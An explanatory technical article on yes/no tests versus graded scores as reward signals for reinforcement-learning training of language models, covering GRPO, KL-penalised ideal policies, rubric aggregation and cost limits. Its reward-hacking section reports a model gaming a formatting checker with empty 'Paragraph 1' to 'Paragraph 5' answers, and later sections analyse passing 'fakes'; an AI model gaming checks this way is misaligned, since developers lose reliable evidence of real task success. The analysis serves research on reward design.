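# Yes/no tests and continuous scores as ways to constrain generated text

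## What a yes/no test and a score are

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, and a developer will want only some of them. To make the wanted answers more likely, the developer states a requirement, has a program or a second model check each answer against it, and trains the model on the results. The check can be a yes/no test, which accepts or rejects the answer, or a score, which places it on a scale.

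Suppose a summary of an article must contain no false statements. A yes/no test compares the summary with the article and returns 1 if it finds nothing false and 0 otherwise. A score from 0 to 10 for the same property might be 9 for a summary with no errors, 7 for one with a wrong date, and 4 for one with several invented facts. The score holds more information, since the test gives 0 to both of the summaries with errors. But the score may also be 9 for one error-free summary and 8 for another, though the requirement gives no basis for the difference. The effect of that one-point difference depends largely on how training uses it.

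Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built a test very close to this one. Their system retrieves passages from web pages, and a language model compares the whole answer with them. The answer gets 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This is a little weaker than requiring no false statements, because a false claim passes if none of the retrieved pages mentions it. One of their comparison runs used a judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade a text, which rated each answer from 0 to 10.

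### Accepted sets and scales

Let y be a text generated in response to a prompt x. A yes/no test is a function v(y) that returns 1 if y belongs to a defined set, called the accepted set, and 0 if it does not. The program or model that carries out the test is the verifier. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example with only five possible texts. The base model (the model before the training in question) produces them with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the test accepts the first three. The base model's pass rate, the share of its texts that the test accepts, is therefore 0.50.

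A score is a function r(y) that gives each text a number on a graded scale, where higher counts as better. Formally, a test is a score with two values, and the training formulas below take either one unchanged. In practice, a test sorts texts into two groups without ranking the texts within each group, while a fine enough score ranks almost every pair of texts, including pairs that deserve a tie. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The answers were scored by Skywork V1, a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI preferences to score texts. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, although both answers are right. Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that year, got −18.8, slightly better than Farah.

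### Targets that stay put and targets that move

An accepted set is a fixed target if it does not change during training or with the model being trained. The test "The final number equals 42" accepts the same texts throughout training. But a yes/no test does not guarantee a fixed target. If the verifier is a language model that its provider updates, or if the evidence comes from a live web search, the accepted set can change while the wording of the test stays the same. Chen and colleagues' target stayed close to fixed because they collected their web pages before training began, mainly to save computation, and their verifier was a separate, larger model than the ones they trained.

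A score can also stay fixed if the developer freezes the reward model, but developers often change how the score is computed during training. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a variant that keeps training the reward model on fresh samples from the model it grades, mixed with 10% older data, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise that model. *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model throughout training to fix its weak spots before the trained model exploits them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) rewrites the grading criteria once rewards saturate.

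*EvoRS* (2026) makes this practice a requirement: the reward system "must continue to evolve with the policy". The argument has some force, because training changes the kind of text the model writes, and a learned grader is least reliable on texts unlike those it learned from. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a grader and a model that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots. Also, when both change, a rising average reward could mean either better text or a more lenient grader. With a fixed test and the same prompts, a lasting rise in the pass rate has to come from the model.

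A judge's standard can also change without anyone intending it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three models score a frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced. The same rule, such as "accept anything rated 7 or more", can therefore accept different texts when the judge's version changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge periodically regrade a set of texts whose human labels never change, so that any change in the grades comes from the judge.

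### The training loop

Reinforcement learning uses a test or a score to change the model. The model in training is called the policy, written π, and is treated as a probability distribution over texts. In each step, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward from the test or the score. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. The next step repeats this with new prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers per step. The first model in the report, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps.

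"Above average" has an exact meaning. For a group of n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the group-relative advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath*, as part of an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the rewards there came from a learned reward model. The algorithm works equally well with a test. Its update for each answer is roughly the advantage times the direction in weight space that makes that answer more probable, with a cap on how far one update can go.

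Suppose the policy writes four summaries, and compare the two signals from the opening example (the ratings are invented for illustration).

| Summary | Test | Advantage | Rating | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing false, plain prose | 1 | +1.00 | 8 | +0.53 |
| B: nothing false, polished prose | 1 | +1.00 | 9 | +1.07 |
| C: one wrong date | 0 | −1.00 | 7 | 0.00 |
| D: several invented facts | 0 | −1.00 | 4 | −1.60 |

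The test gives A and B the same push. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) note in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, within any group, all accepted answers share one advantage and all rejected answers share another. The rating gives B twice the push of A, although both meet the requirement, and does not penalize C for its wrong date. In a group of worse summaries, C would be rated above average, so training would make it more likely despite the wrong date. The test would reject that whole group and give no signal, because identical rewards leave every advantage at zero. Neither outcome is obviously better.

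Most versions of the loop also hold the policy near the base model. Writing a for the base model, the objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ a)

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/a(y)) over texts the policy writes. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. In Dymetman's toy case the untouched base model scores 0.50 with no penalty. A policy that always writes the first text passes every time, but its divergence is log(1/0.10), about 2.30. At β = 0.1 the objective comes to 0.77, so the change pays. At β = 1 it comes to −1.30, and the policy would do better to stay where it started. With a test, many different distributions reach a pass rate of 1, and the penalty is what separates them.

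Values of β vary a lot in practice. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Some developers leave the penalty out.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues describe it using two functions: the true objective, which nobody can compute directly, and a proxy used in its place during training. Hacking occurs when training makes the model more likely to produce texts that score well on the proxy and badly on the true objective.

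*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of language models, gives a short example of a model exploiting a yes/no test. The prompt asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs with a divider between them. The trained model answered only with "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to "Paragraph 5". The reward in this part of the training came from a program that checked the formatting constraint but not the pen's length. A yes/no test gives no extra reward for improving a text that already passes, but if the test also accepts texts the developer did not intend, training can lead the model to produce them.

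### From preferences to verifiable rewards

Yes/no tests and scores came into large-scale language-model training at different times. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins its account in 2022 with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to score the preferred answer higher, and reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT to produce answers with higher scores.

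*Tulu 3* named the alternative reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It kept the same objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, over about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction following. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only rewards from rules that checked answers and format. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during training. DeepSeek-R1 brought back preference scores for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

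### Three distinctions

"Verifiable" and "two-valued" are separate properties, so this history does not necessarily show tests replacing scores. Discussions of reward design often treat three questions with separate answers as one.

Verifiable rewards mostly have two values, but they can have more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines them as taking any whole number from 0 to some maximum K. DeepSeek-R1 also had a reward for sticking to one language, equal to the share of words in the target language. A program computes this reward, and it can take any value between 0 and 1.

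Yang and colleagues list learned reward models, rules or programs, and judges as sources of the signal. Any of these can give two values or many. The factual-accuracy test of Chen and colleagues gives two values and is subject to the errors of the prompted language model that produces it. An exact-match check on a mathematics answer also gives two values, but it makes different errors, such as failing to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format.

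A requirement can be a limit to meet or a quantity to maximise. Under a 200-word limit, a text of 150 words is no better than one of 190, whereas more of a quantity to maximise always counts as better. Training with a limit still maximises the pass rate, but a single text has nothing further to gain once it meets the limit. Many systems combine the two. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a preference-based reward that drops to zero if the answer contains a fabricated reference. *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) rewards the quality of a solution only if it satisfies every constraint, but also gives partial credit for each constraint met, so the reward is graded even below the limit.

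Many comparisons of tests with scores change more than one thing at once. When DeepSeek chose rules over neural reward models, it changed what produced the signal and, for the most part, the number of values too, so its experience cannot show which change mattered. Chen and colleagues compared their test with a judge's 0–10 rating, but the rating covered overall quality, so the criterion changed along with the scale. Their other graded baseline rewards factual support claim by claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares against the same two kinds of reward, but adds terms for detail and relevance to the graded one. Practical advice does not always pair programmed rewards with yes/no values either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends rewards computed by a program wherever possible, but also prefers continuous rewards to binary ones, on the grounds that a smooth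 signal gives training a direction to move in. Viswanathan and colleagues have the cleanest design among these, because they round one reward model's output into a few levels, which changes only the number of values and keeps the grader and prompts the same.

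## How one requirement is written as a test or as a score

Suppose a model gives two answers to the instruction "Summarise this article in German, in under 100 words, and cover its main finding". Answer A has 82 words of plain German and states the finding in one sentence. Answer B has 130 words of polished German and explains the finding in detail. Only A follows the instruction. The table gives the reward for each answer under the main forms of test and score in use. The figures for the classifier, the judge's rating and the reward model are invented for illustration.

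| Form | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks the length | 1 | 0 |
| Program checks the language | 1 | 1 |
| Judge answers yes or no: is the main finding there? | 1 | 1 |
| All three parts required at once | 1 | 0 |
| Fraction of parts satisfied | 1 | 0.67 |
| Classifier's probability that the finding is there | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Same classifier, cut at 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge's overall rating, 0–10 | 7 | 8 |
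| Reward model trained on pairs | 1.2 | 2.0 |

B scores higher in the last four rows. The two classifiers are designed to score only the main finding, so length doesn't affect them. The judge's rating and the reward model's score cover the whole answer, but B's polish outweighs its 30 extra words in both, so neither shows that B broke the length limit.

### Checking each part

A program can count the words and identify the language, but it cannot reliably decide whether the summary covers the main finding. It could search for a keyword, but a text can contain the keyword without stating the finding. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, therefore uses rules for "hard" constraints such as length and a judge for "soft" ones such as tone. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way for document-drafting tasks. One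 of its tasks calls for a section in German on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships. A program can check the requirement that the word "tournament" appear at least three times, but a judge has to decide whether the section describes the event's origins, as the task also requires.

A language model's yes/no verdicts can be quite unreliable. In *LIFT*, the judge's verdicts reached an F1 of 0.73 against human annotations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised its verifier's F1 from 0.515 to 0.728 by fine-tuning it on human verdicts. Even when a verdict is wrong, a person can at least read the question and dispute the answer.

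When a program can check a pattern, a system can also enforce it while the model writes, but the resulting text can be repetitive. One output in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) repeated the word "end" 46 times before it met its constraint.

### All parts at once, or a fraction of them

Write vᵢ for the result of part i, either 0 or 1. The two usual ways to combine n parts are

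all at once: v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

fraction: (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

He et al. give a real example in which seven yes/no questions test a list of hikes in the Ozarks. The answer passed six and failed one because its headers were bold but not italic and underlined. It scores 0 under the first formula and 0.86 under the second.

The total in that fraction can take eight values, although each item has only two. The number of possible totals grows faster with each added item when the weights are unequal. For example, three items weighted 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 also give eight totals. Goldstein and colleagues use a weighted sum, with 10% for following the outline and 90% for everything else. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a formula in which some criteria subtract their weight when the text fails them and add nothing when it meets them. All of these are graded scores made of yes/no items, so calling a reward "binary"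 is ambiguous, because the word could describe either the items or the total.

The fraction doesn't show which parts failed. Answer B gets 0.67, and so would an 82-word English summary that covers the finding, although it may be useless to a German reader. *Rubrics to Tokens* calls this reward ambiguity. With the product, if the model almost never satisfies every part, nearly all its answers get 0 and training has little to learn from. As a compromise, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Without this rule, high scores on nonessential criteria could make up for failing an essential one.

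He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, with each reward and with an equal mix of the two. The share of answers that met every criterion, averaged over three categories, rose from 51.4% to 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 53.6% with the fraction. This measure is itself all-or-nothing, which favours the reward of the same form. The fraction did better in one category, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4% against 56.4%. The paper reports 55.7% for the mix, between the other two, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8%, so its rank is uncertain.

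*Rubrics to Tokens* compared an all-or-nothing reward with a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met, using three small models. The all-or-nothing reward did better on every measure for Qwen2.5-7B, and the results for Qwen3-4B were mixed. For Llama 3.2 3B, training on the fraction became unstable. The model ended at 68.2% on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, compared with 70.6% before training and 76.2% with the all-or-nothing reward. The two rewards came within 0.4 points of each other for all three models on the average share of criteria met, a measure that ought to favour the fraction.

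*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of training to explain why partial credit can hurt. In this model, the push on a text equals its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. Suppose there are three possible texts: a correct one with probability 0.01, a half-correct one with 0.40 and a worthless one with 0.59. If the half-correct text gets half credit, the average reward is 0.21. The half-correct text then gets a push of 0.40 × 0.29 = 0.116, while the correct text gets 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.008, about fifteen times less. Training therefore concentrates on the half-correct text and can stay there for a very long time. Without partial credit, the push on the half-correct text is slightly negative.

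They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with prompts that carried two constraints. When the model found one constraint easier at the start, it could end up learning only that one from half credit but both from the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases with a large initial gap, though, the model learned both constraints quickly from half credit and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. All-or-nothing looks like the better default if the starting model sometimes meets every constraint. If it almost never does, partial credit may be the only way to start learning.

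### A classifier's probability, and where to cut it

A classifier is a model trained to sort texts into classes, and its raw output is usually a probability. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained one to estimate whether a text satisfies a given constraint. Instead of using human labels, they generated one answer with the constraint in the prompt, which they labelled 1, and one without it, which they labelled 0. Some of these labels must be wrong, since an answer can satisfy a constraint by accident, but a classifier trained on manual labels was not significantly more accurate. Their reward averages the program's 0/1 results and the classifier's probabilities, which would give A 0.94 and B 0.66.

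Using the probability directly as the score rewards the classifier's confidence. B gets 0.97 for the main finding and A gets 0.81, although both state it, so a model could score higher by making the finding more obvious to the classifier. A cutoff at 0.5 removes this difference because both answers pass, while a cutoff at 0.9 wrongly fails A. The cutoff therefore determines which errors the test makes, but no cutoff can correct a classifier that ranks texts wrongly. Rounding a reward model's scores into several levels does the same thing with more cutoffs.

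*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes how a yes/no test and a probability score change a model's distribution. The test removes every text that violates the requirement and rescales the rest. The score instead multiplies each text's weight by its probability of satisfying the requirement, so a text with a 10% chance keeps a tenth of its weight.

*Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (2024) combines the two forms by giving a score of 1 to any text within a target window and lowering the score linearly outside it. If the length score in the German example fell to zero at 200 words, B would get 0.7 and every text under 100 words would get 1. Shortening a text therefore raises its score only until it fits the limit.

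### Ratings and learned preferences

A judge's rating can cover anything a prompt can describe, but what a 7 means depends on the judge. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that language models' ratings agreed best with people's on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. People's ratings agreed well with each other on every scale, and so did the models', which suggests that the two groups use the numbers differently.

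A reward model trained on pairs avoids asking for numbers at all. The usual link between its scores and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the table, B scores 0.8 more than A, so the formula predicts that people would choose B about 69% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. No particular score therefore means "follows the instruction". He and colleagues call such signals "usually uninterpretable".

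A continuous score can contain a yes/no test if its zero is meaningful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a harmfulness model that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers and from yes/no labels of whether each answer is safe. Each label is treated as a comparison with an imaginary answer that scores 0, so a positive score means the answer is unsafe.

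Ren and colleagues compared several graders on 100 sets of answers that people had ranked by how well they met the constraints. With four constraints per instruction, the rank correlation with people's rankings was 0.78 for a 32-billion-parameter judge, 0.59 for a reward model trained on pairs, and 0.63 for their per-constraint classifier. The judge took 25.3 seconds, and the other two took 0.3 and 0.2 seconds. With five constraints, the reward model's correlation fell to 0.49, while the classifier's fell only to 0.61. The judge's lead may come mostly from its size, because a 7-billion-parameter verifier, the same size as the reward model and the classifier, reached only 0.59. That verifier took 5.2 seconds.

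### A limit beside a task reward

The forms so far turn the requirement into the reward. A developer can instead maximise a reward for the task and treat the requirement as a side condition. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this with one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm, called the cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes out the objective, which in the notation used here is

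maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ a), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where c is the cost and d the limit. If c is 1 for a text that fails the test and 0 otherwise, E[c] is the share of texts that fail, and d = 0.05 tolerates one in twenty.

The standard way to solve this is to subtract λ · (E[c] − d) from the objective. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as the price of a violation. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

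λ ← max(0, λ + η · (E[c] − d))

where η is a step size. Suppose λ is 1.00, η is 2, and 20% of the summaries fail against a limit of 5%. Then λ rises by 2 × 0.15, to 1.30. A failing text now loses 1.30, so failing pays only if it gains more than that on the task. When the failure rate drops below 5%, λ falls and violations become cheaper again. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same mechanism with a cap on the multiplier. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, translate rules such as "Do not reveal private data" into cost functions and give each its own multiplier.

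The limit in this formula applies to an average, so a very safe answer can offset an unsafe one. Peng and colleagues give an example with a limit of zero and two answers whose costs are −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. This can't happen if every cost is 0 or 1, because no cost is negative, and an average of zero then means that every text passes. A limit above zero still doesn't determine which texts fail. With a 5% failure rate, the failures could be spread across many kinds of prompt, or they could be every answer to one kind.

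Peng and colleagues replace the cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones in the average. They compared this with *Safe RLHF* on Llama 3.2 3B. *Safe RLHF* brought the average cost to −6.92, well inside the limit, but only 76.7% of its answers were safe. With the changed cost, 91.5% were. These shares come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal. GPT-4, which played no part in the training signal, rated fewer answers safe under both methods, 45.9% and 68.6%, but found a wider gap between them. The per-text version therefore helps a good deal, but it is far from guaranteeing that every answer is safe.

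*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a limit on the average is more practical than a limit on every text, which would require training against the worst possible answer and so be brittle. Other methods fall between the two, such as one that requires a safety guarantee to hold with high confidence.

Even when every text must meet the limit, the task reward still affects what the model writes. If the task reward rises with each fact in the German summary, the summaries will tend towards 99 words. If the program counts words by the spaces between them, the model can fit in even more facts by using long German compounds. These summaries follow the rule, but they are at the edge of the accepted set, where a small error in the test matters most. Training with the test as the only reward does not push texts towards that edge. Peng and colleagues saw a related effect of the task reward under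 an average limit. They started with a model that already met the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model any safer, because only helpfulness was left to improve.

### Requirements on the outputs as a whole

Some requirements do not concern any single text. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, separate pointwise constraints, which every text must satisfy, from distributional constraints, which apply to the model's output taken together. They write both as the average of a feature φ that is 1 if a text has some property and 0 if it does not:

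E[φ_sports] = 1.0 (every biography is about an athlete)

E[φ_female] = 0.5 (half of the biographies are about women)

The starting model, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. No per-text test can express the requirement that half the biographies be about women, because no single biography violates it. If the test accepts all biographies, the share stays at 7.4%, and if it accepts only those of women, the share becomes 100%. A test could reach half by accepting every biography of a woman and rejecting about 92% of those of men, but it would have to choose which to reject arbitrarily, and the same rejection rate would not produce half for a starting model with a different share.

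Khalifa and colleagues instead look for the distribution that meets the target and stays as close as possible to the base model. It has the form

p(y) ∝ a(y) · e^(w · φ(y))

where the weight w depends on the target. Going from 7.4% to 50% requires e^w = 12.5, or w ≈ 2.5. Each biography of a woman becomes 12.5 times more probable relative to each biography of a man, and the proportions within each group stay as they were. For a pointwise constraint w grows without limit, and the result is the filtered model, meaning the base model restricted to the texts that pass.

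The formula meets the target exactly, but a language model trained to imitate it may not. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%. When the biographies also had to be about scientists, the share about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, and 28.8% were about women.

An average cost limit is also a distributional constraint. "At most 5% of summaries exceed the word limit" applies to the model's output as a whole, so no single summary can satisfy or break it. Such a limit suits a requirement about rates. If every text must comply, it only approximates the requirement.

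### The forms compared

| Form | What it can express | Cost | Can a person inspect it? | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Anything a rule can compute | Very low | Yes, by reading the code | Edge cases, such as what counts as a word |
| All parts at once | Any list of yes/no items | Sum of the items | Yes, item by item | A 0 does not show which part failed |
| Fraction of parts | The same, with weights if needed | Sum of the items | Yes, item by item | Different failures get the same total |
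| Classifier, probability | Properties with labelled examples | Low once trained | Hardly | Confidence looks like quality |
| Classifier, cut | The same | Low once trained | Only the cut | Where the cut belongs |
| Judge's 0–10 rating | Anything a prompt can describe | High | The prompt, and reasons if the judge gives them | What each number means |
| Reward model from pairs | Overall preference | Low once trained, but needs many comparisons | Hardly | No score means "requirement met" |
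| Limit on average cost | A tolerated rate of violations beside a task | Cost model or test, plus tuning | The limit, yes | Which texts violate |
| Distributional target | Shares across all outputs | Many samples | The target, yes | No single text is right or wrong |

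## What training on each signal makes of a model

Most training loops maximize average reward minus a KL penalty. This objective has an exact best solution if the policy can be any distribution over texts. A real network can only approximate that solution, but training pushes the model toward it, and the solution for a yes/no test is quite different from the solution for a continuous score.

### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

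For a given prompt, the best policy is

p(y) = a(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where a is the base model, r the reward, and Z the sum of a(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this with a Lagrange multiplier, written ℓ here, for the condition that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

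r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/a(y)) + 1) + ℓ = 0

so log π(y) equals log a(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every text. At this point, moving a little probability from one text to another gains exactly as much reward as it costs in divergence.

Dymetman shows that no other policy does as well. For any policy q, the objective can be rewritten as

β · (log Z − KL(q ‖ p))

The divergence is lowest only when q equals p, so p is the unique best policy. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as moving the policy towards p.

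Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because dividing by Z cancels it. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Tulu 3 gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so a β of 0.05 there is equivalent to 0.005 on a 0/1 scale.

Z also cancels when comparing two texts:

p(y) / p(y′) = (a(y) / a(y′)) · e^((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, a gap of 0.01 between two outputs' scores multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000.

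### A test keeps the base model's proportions

A yes/no test gives every accepted text the same reward, so the exponential factor between any two of them is 1. If the base model writes one accepted text twice as often as another, the ideal policy does too, at any β. A correct answer that the base model rarely writes therefore stays rare relative to common ones, however small β is.

What β does control is how much probability moves from rejected texts to accepted ones. Write A₁ for the base model's pass rate and μ for the ideal policy's. Then

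μ = A₁ · e^(1/β) / (1 − A₁ + A₁ · e^(1/β))

In terms of odds, training multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). Solving for β gives the inverse:

1/β = log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − A₁) / A₁)

| β | Base pass rate 1% | Base pass rate 10% | Base pass rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.995% |

The same β can therefore produce very different pass rates for different models and prompts. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate instead, estimating the base model's pass rate A₁ by running the verifier on its samples, and computing β from these two rates. A target of 90% needs a β of about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time.

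As β goes to 0, the rejected texts lose all their probability and the ideal policy becomes the filtered model, written p* here:

p*(y) = a(y) / A₁ if the test accepts y, and 0 otherwise

This is the closest distribution to the base model that always passes, and the proof is short. Let q be any policy that writes only accepted texts. For each of those texts a(y) = A₁ · p*(y), and substituting this into the divergence gives

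KL(q ‖ a) = KL(q ‖ p*) + log(1/A₁)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q is the filtered model. The distance from the base model to the filtered model is therefore −ln A₁.

Khalifa and colleagues train a model to imitate this distribution directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) does the same for mathematical proofs that a program can check. The usual training loop approaches the distribution only indirectly, as β shrinks.

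### The five-text example with a test and with a score

In Dymetman's toy case, the three accepted texts have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Dividing them by the pass rate of 0.50 gives a filtered model of (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

Suppose a score replaces the test, giving the three accepted texts 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and the others 0. The score still separates acceptable texts from unacceptable ones perfectly, but it also ranks the acceptable ones. The table gives the ideal policy's probabilities for texts 1, 2 and 3, and its KL distance from the base model.

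| β | Test: texts 1, 2, 3 | KL | Score: texts 1, 2, 3 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.16, 0.32, 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.49, 0.39, 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.75, 0.22, 0.02 | 1.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 2.21 |
| towards 0 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.69 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.30 |

At β = 1 the two policies are nearly the same, though training on the score moves the model slightly less than training on the test. The policies diverge once β is small compared with the gaps between the scores. By β = 0.1, nearly every text from the model trained on the test passes, so lowering β further changes that model very little. In the model trained on the score, it continues to shift probability to text 1, the rarest of the three in the base model.

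The test's limit of 0.69 is −ln 0.50. For a score with a highest value, the limit is −ln of the total base probability of the texts that reach that value. Only text 1 reaches it here, so the limit is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. If all three texts shared the top score, the limit would again be 0.69.

A continuous score can move a policy much further from the base model than a yes/no test can. If each token of a particular 200-token answer has a probability of about one half, the base model produces that answer with probability of about 2^−200. A score that ranks this answer alone at the top could therefore move the policy up to 139 nats of KL divergence from the base model. If the base model passes a yes/no test 1% of the time, the ideal policy for that test is at most 4.6 nats away, however long the texts are.

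Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did every 400 steps, widens the difference between training on a test and training on a score. If each stage reached its ideal policy, k stages would have the same effect as dividing β by k. Training on a fixed test would still approach the original base model restricted to outputs that pass, whereas training on a score would concentrate the policy further at each stage.

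A developer may want this concentration if text 1 really is the best of the three. But the ideal policy stops producing texts 2 and 3 because of differences of 0.1, even if those differences come from the grader's taste or from noise.

### How common a bad kind of text can become

Suppose some texts pass the test without being what the developer wanted. Call them fakes, and let ε be the probability that the base model writes one. Even if every fake passes, their total probability in the filtered model is at most

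ε / A₁

because filtering divides the probability of each accepted text by A₁. If the base model writes fakes 2% of the time and has a pass rate of 20%, at most 10% of the filtered model's texts are fakes. If the test catches half of the fakes and the pass rate is still 20%, the share is 5%.

The bound also holds for the ideal policy at any β above zero. That policy multiplies the probability of each accepted text by μ/A₁, which is at most 1/A₁, and lowers the probability of each rejected text. Lowering β therefore cannot raise the share of fakes above the bound.

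A continuous score gives no such protection if fakes get even slightly higher values than good texts. The same base model produces 2% fakes, 18% good texts and 80% texts that fail. If the score is 1.0 for fakes, 0.9 for good texts and 0 for the rest, fakes make up 23% of the ideal policy's output at β = 0.1, 45% at 0.05, 94% at 0.02 and over 99.9% at 0.01. With the yes/no test, they make up about 10% at all four values of β.

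If the score rates good texts at 1.0 and fakes at 0.9, the result reverses. Fakes fall to 1.5% at β = 0.05 and to less than 0.1% at β = 0.02, while the test leaves them at 10%. A score can therefore be much better or much worse than a test, depending on whether it ranks fakes below good texts. The argument for the test is that it limits how bad the outcome can be, even if no one knows which texts are fake.

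That limit is sometimes too weak to be useful. In the example above, it allows fakes to become five times as common, and it rules out nothing once ε is as large as A₁. On a hard problem, the base model might write a real solution 0.1% of the time and a passing fake 0.9% of the time. The pass rate is then 1%, and 90% of the filtered model's texts are fakes. The limit gives the most protection when the base model already passes fairly often.

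### Quantilizers

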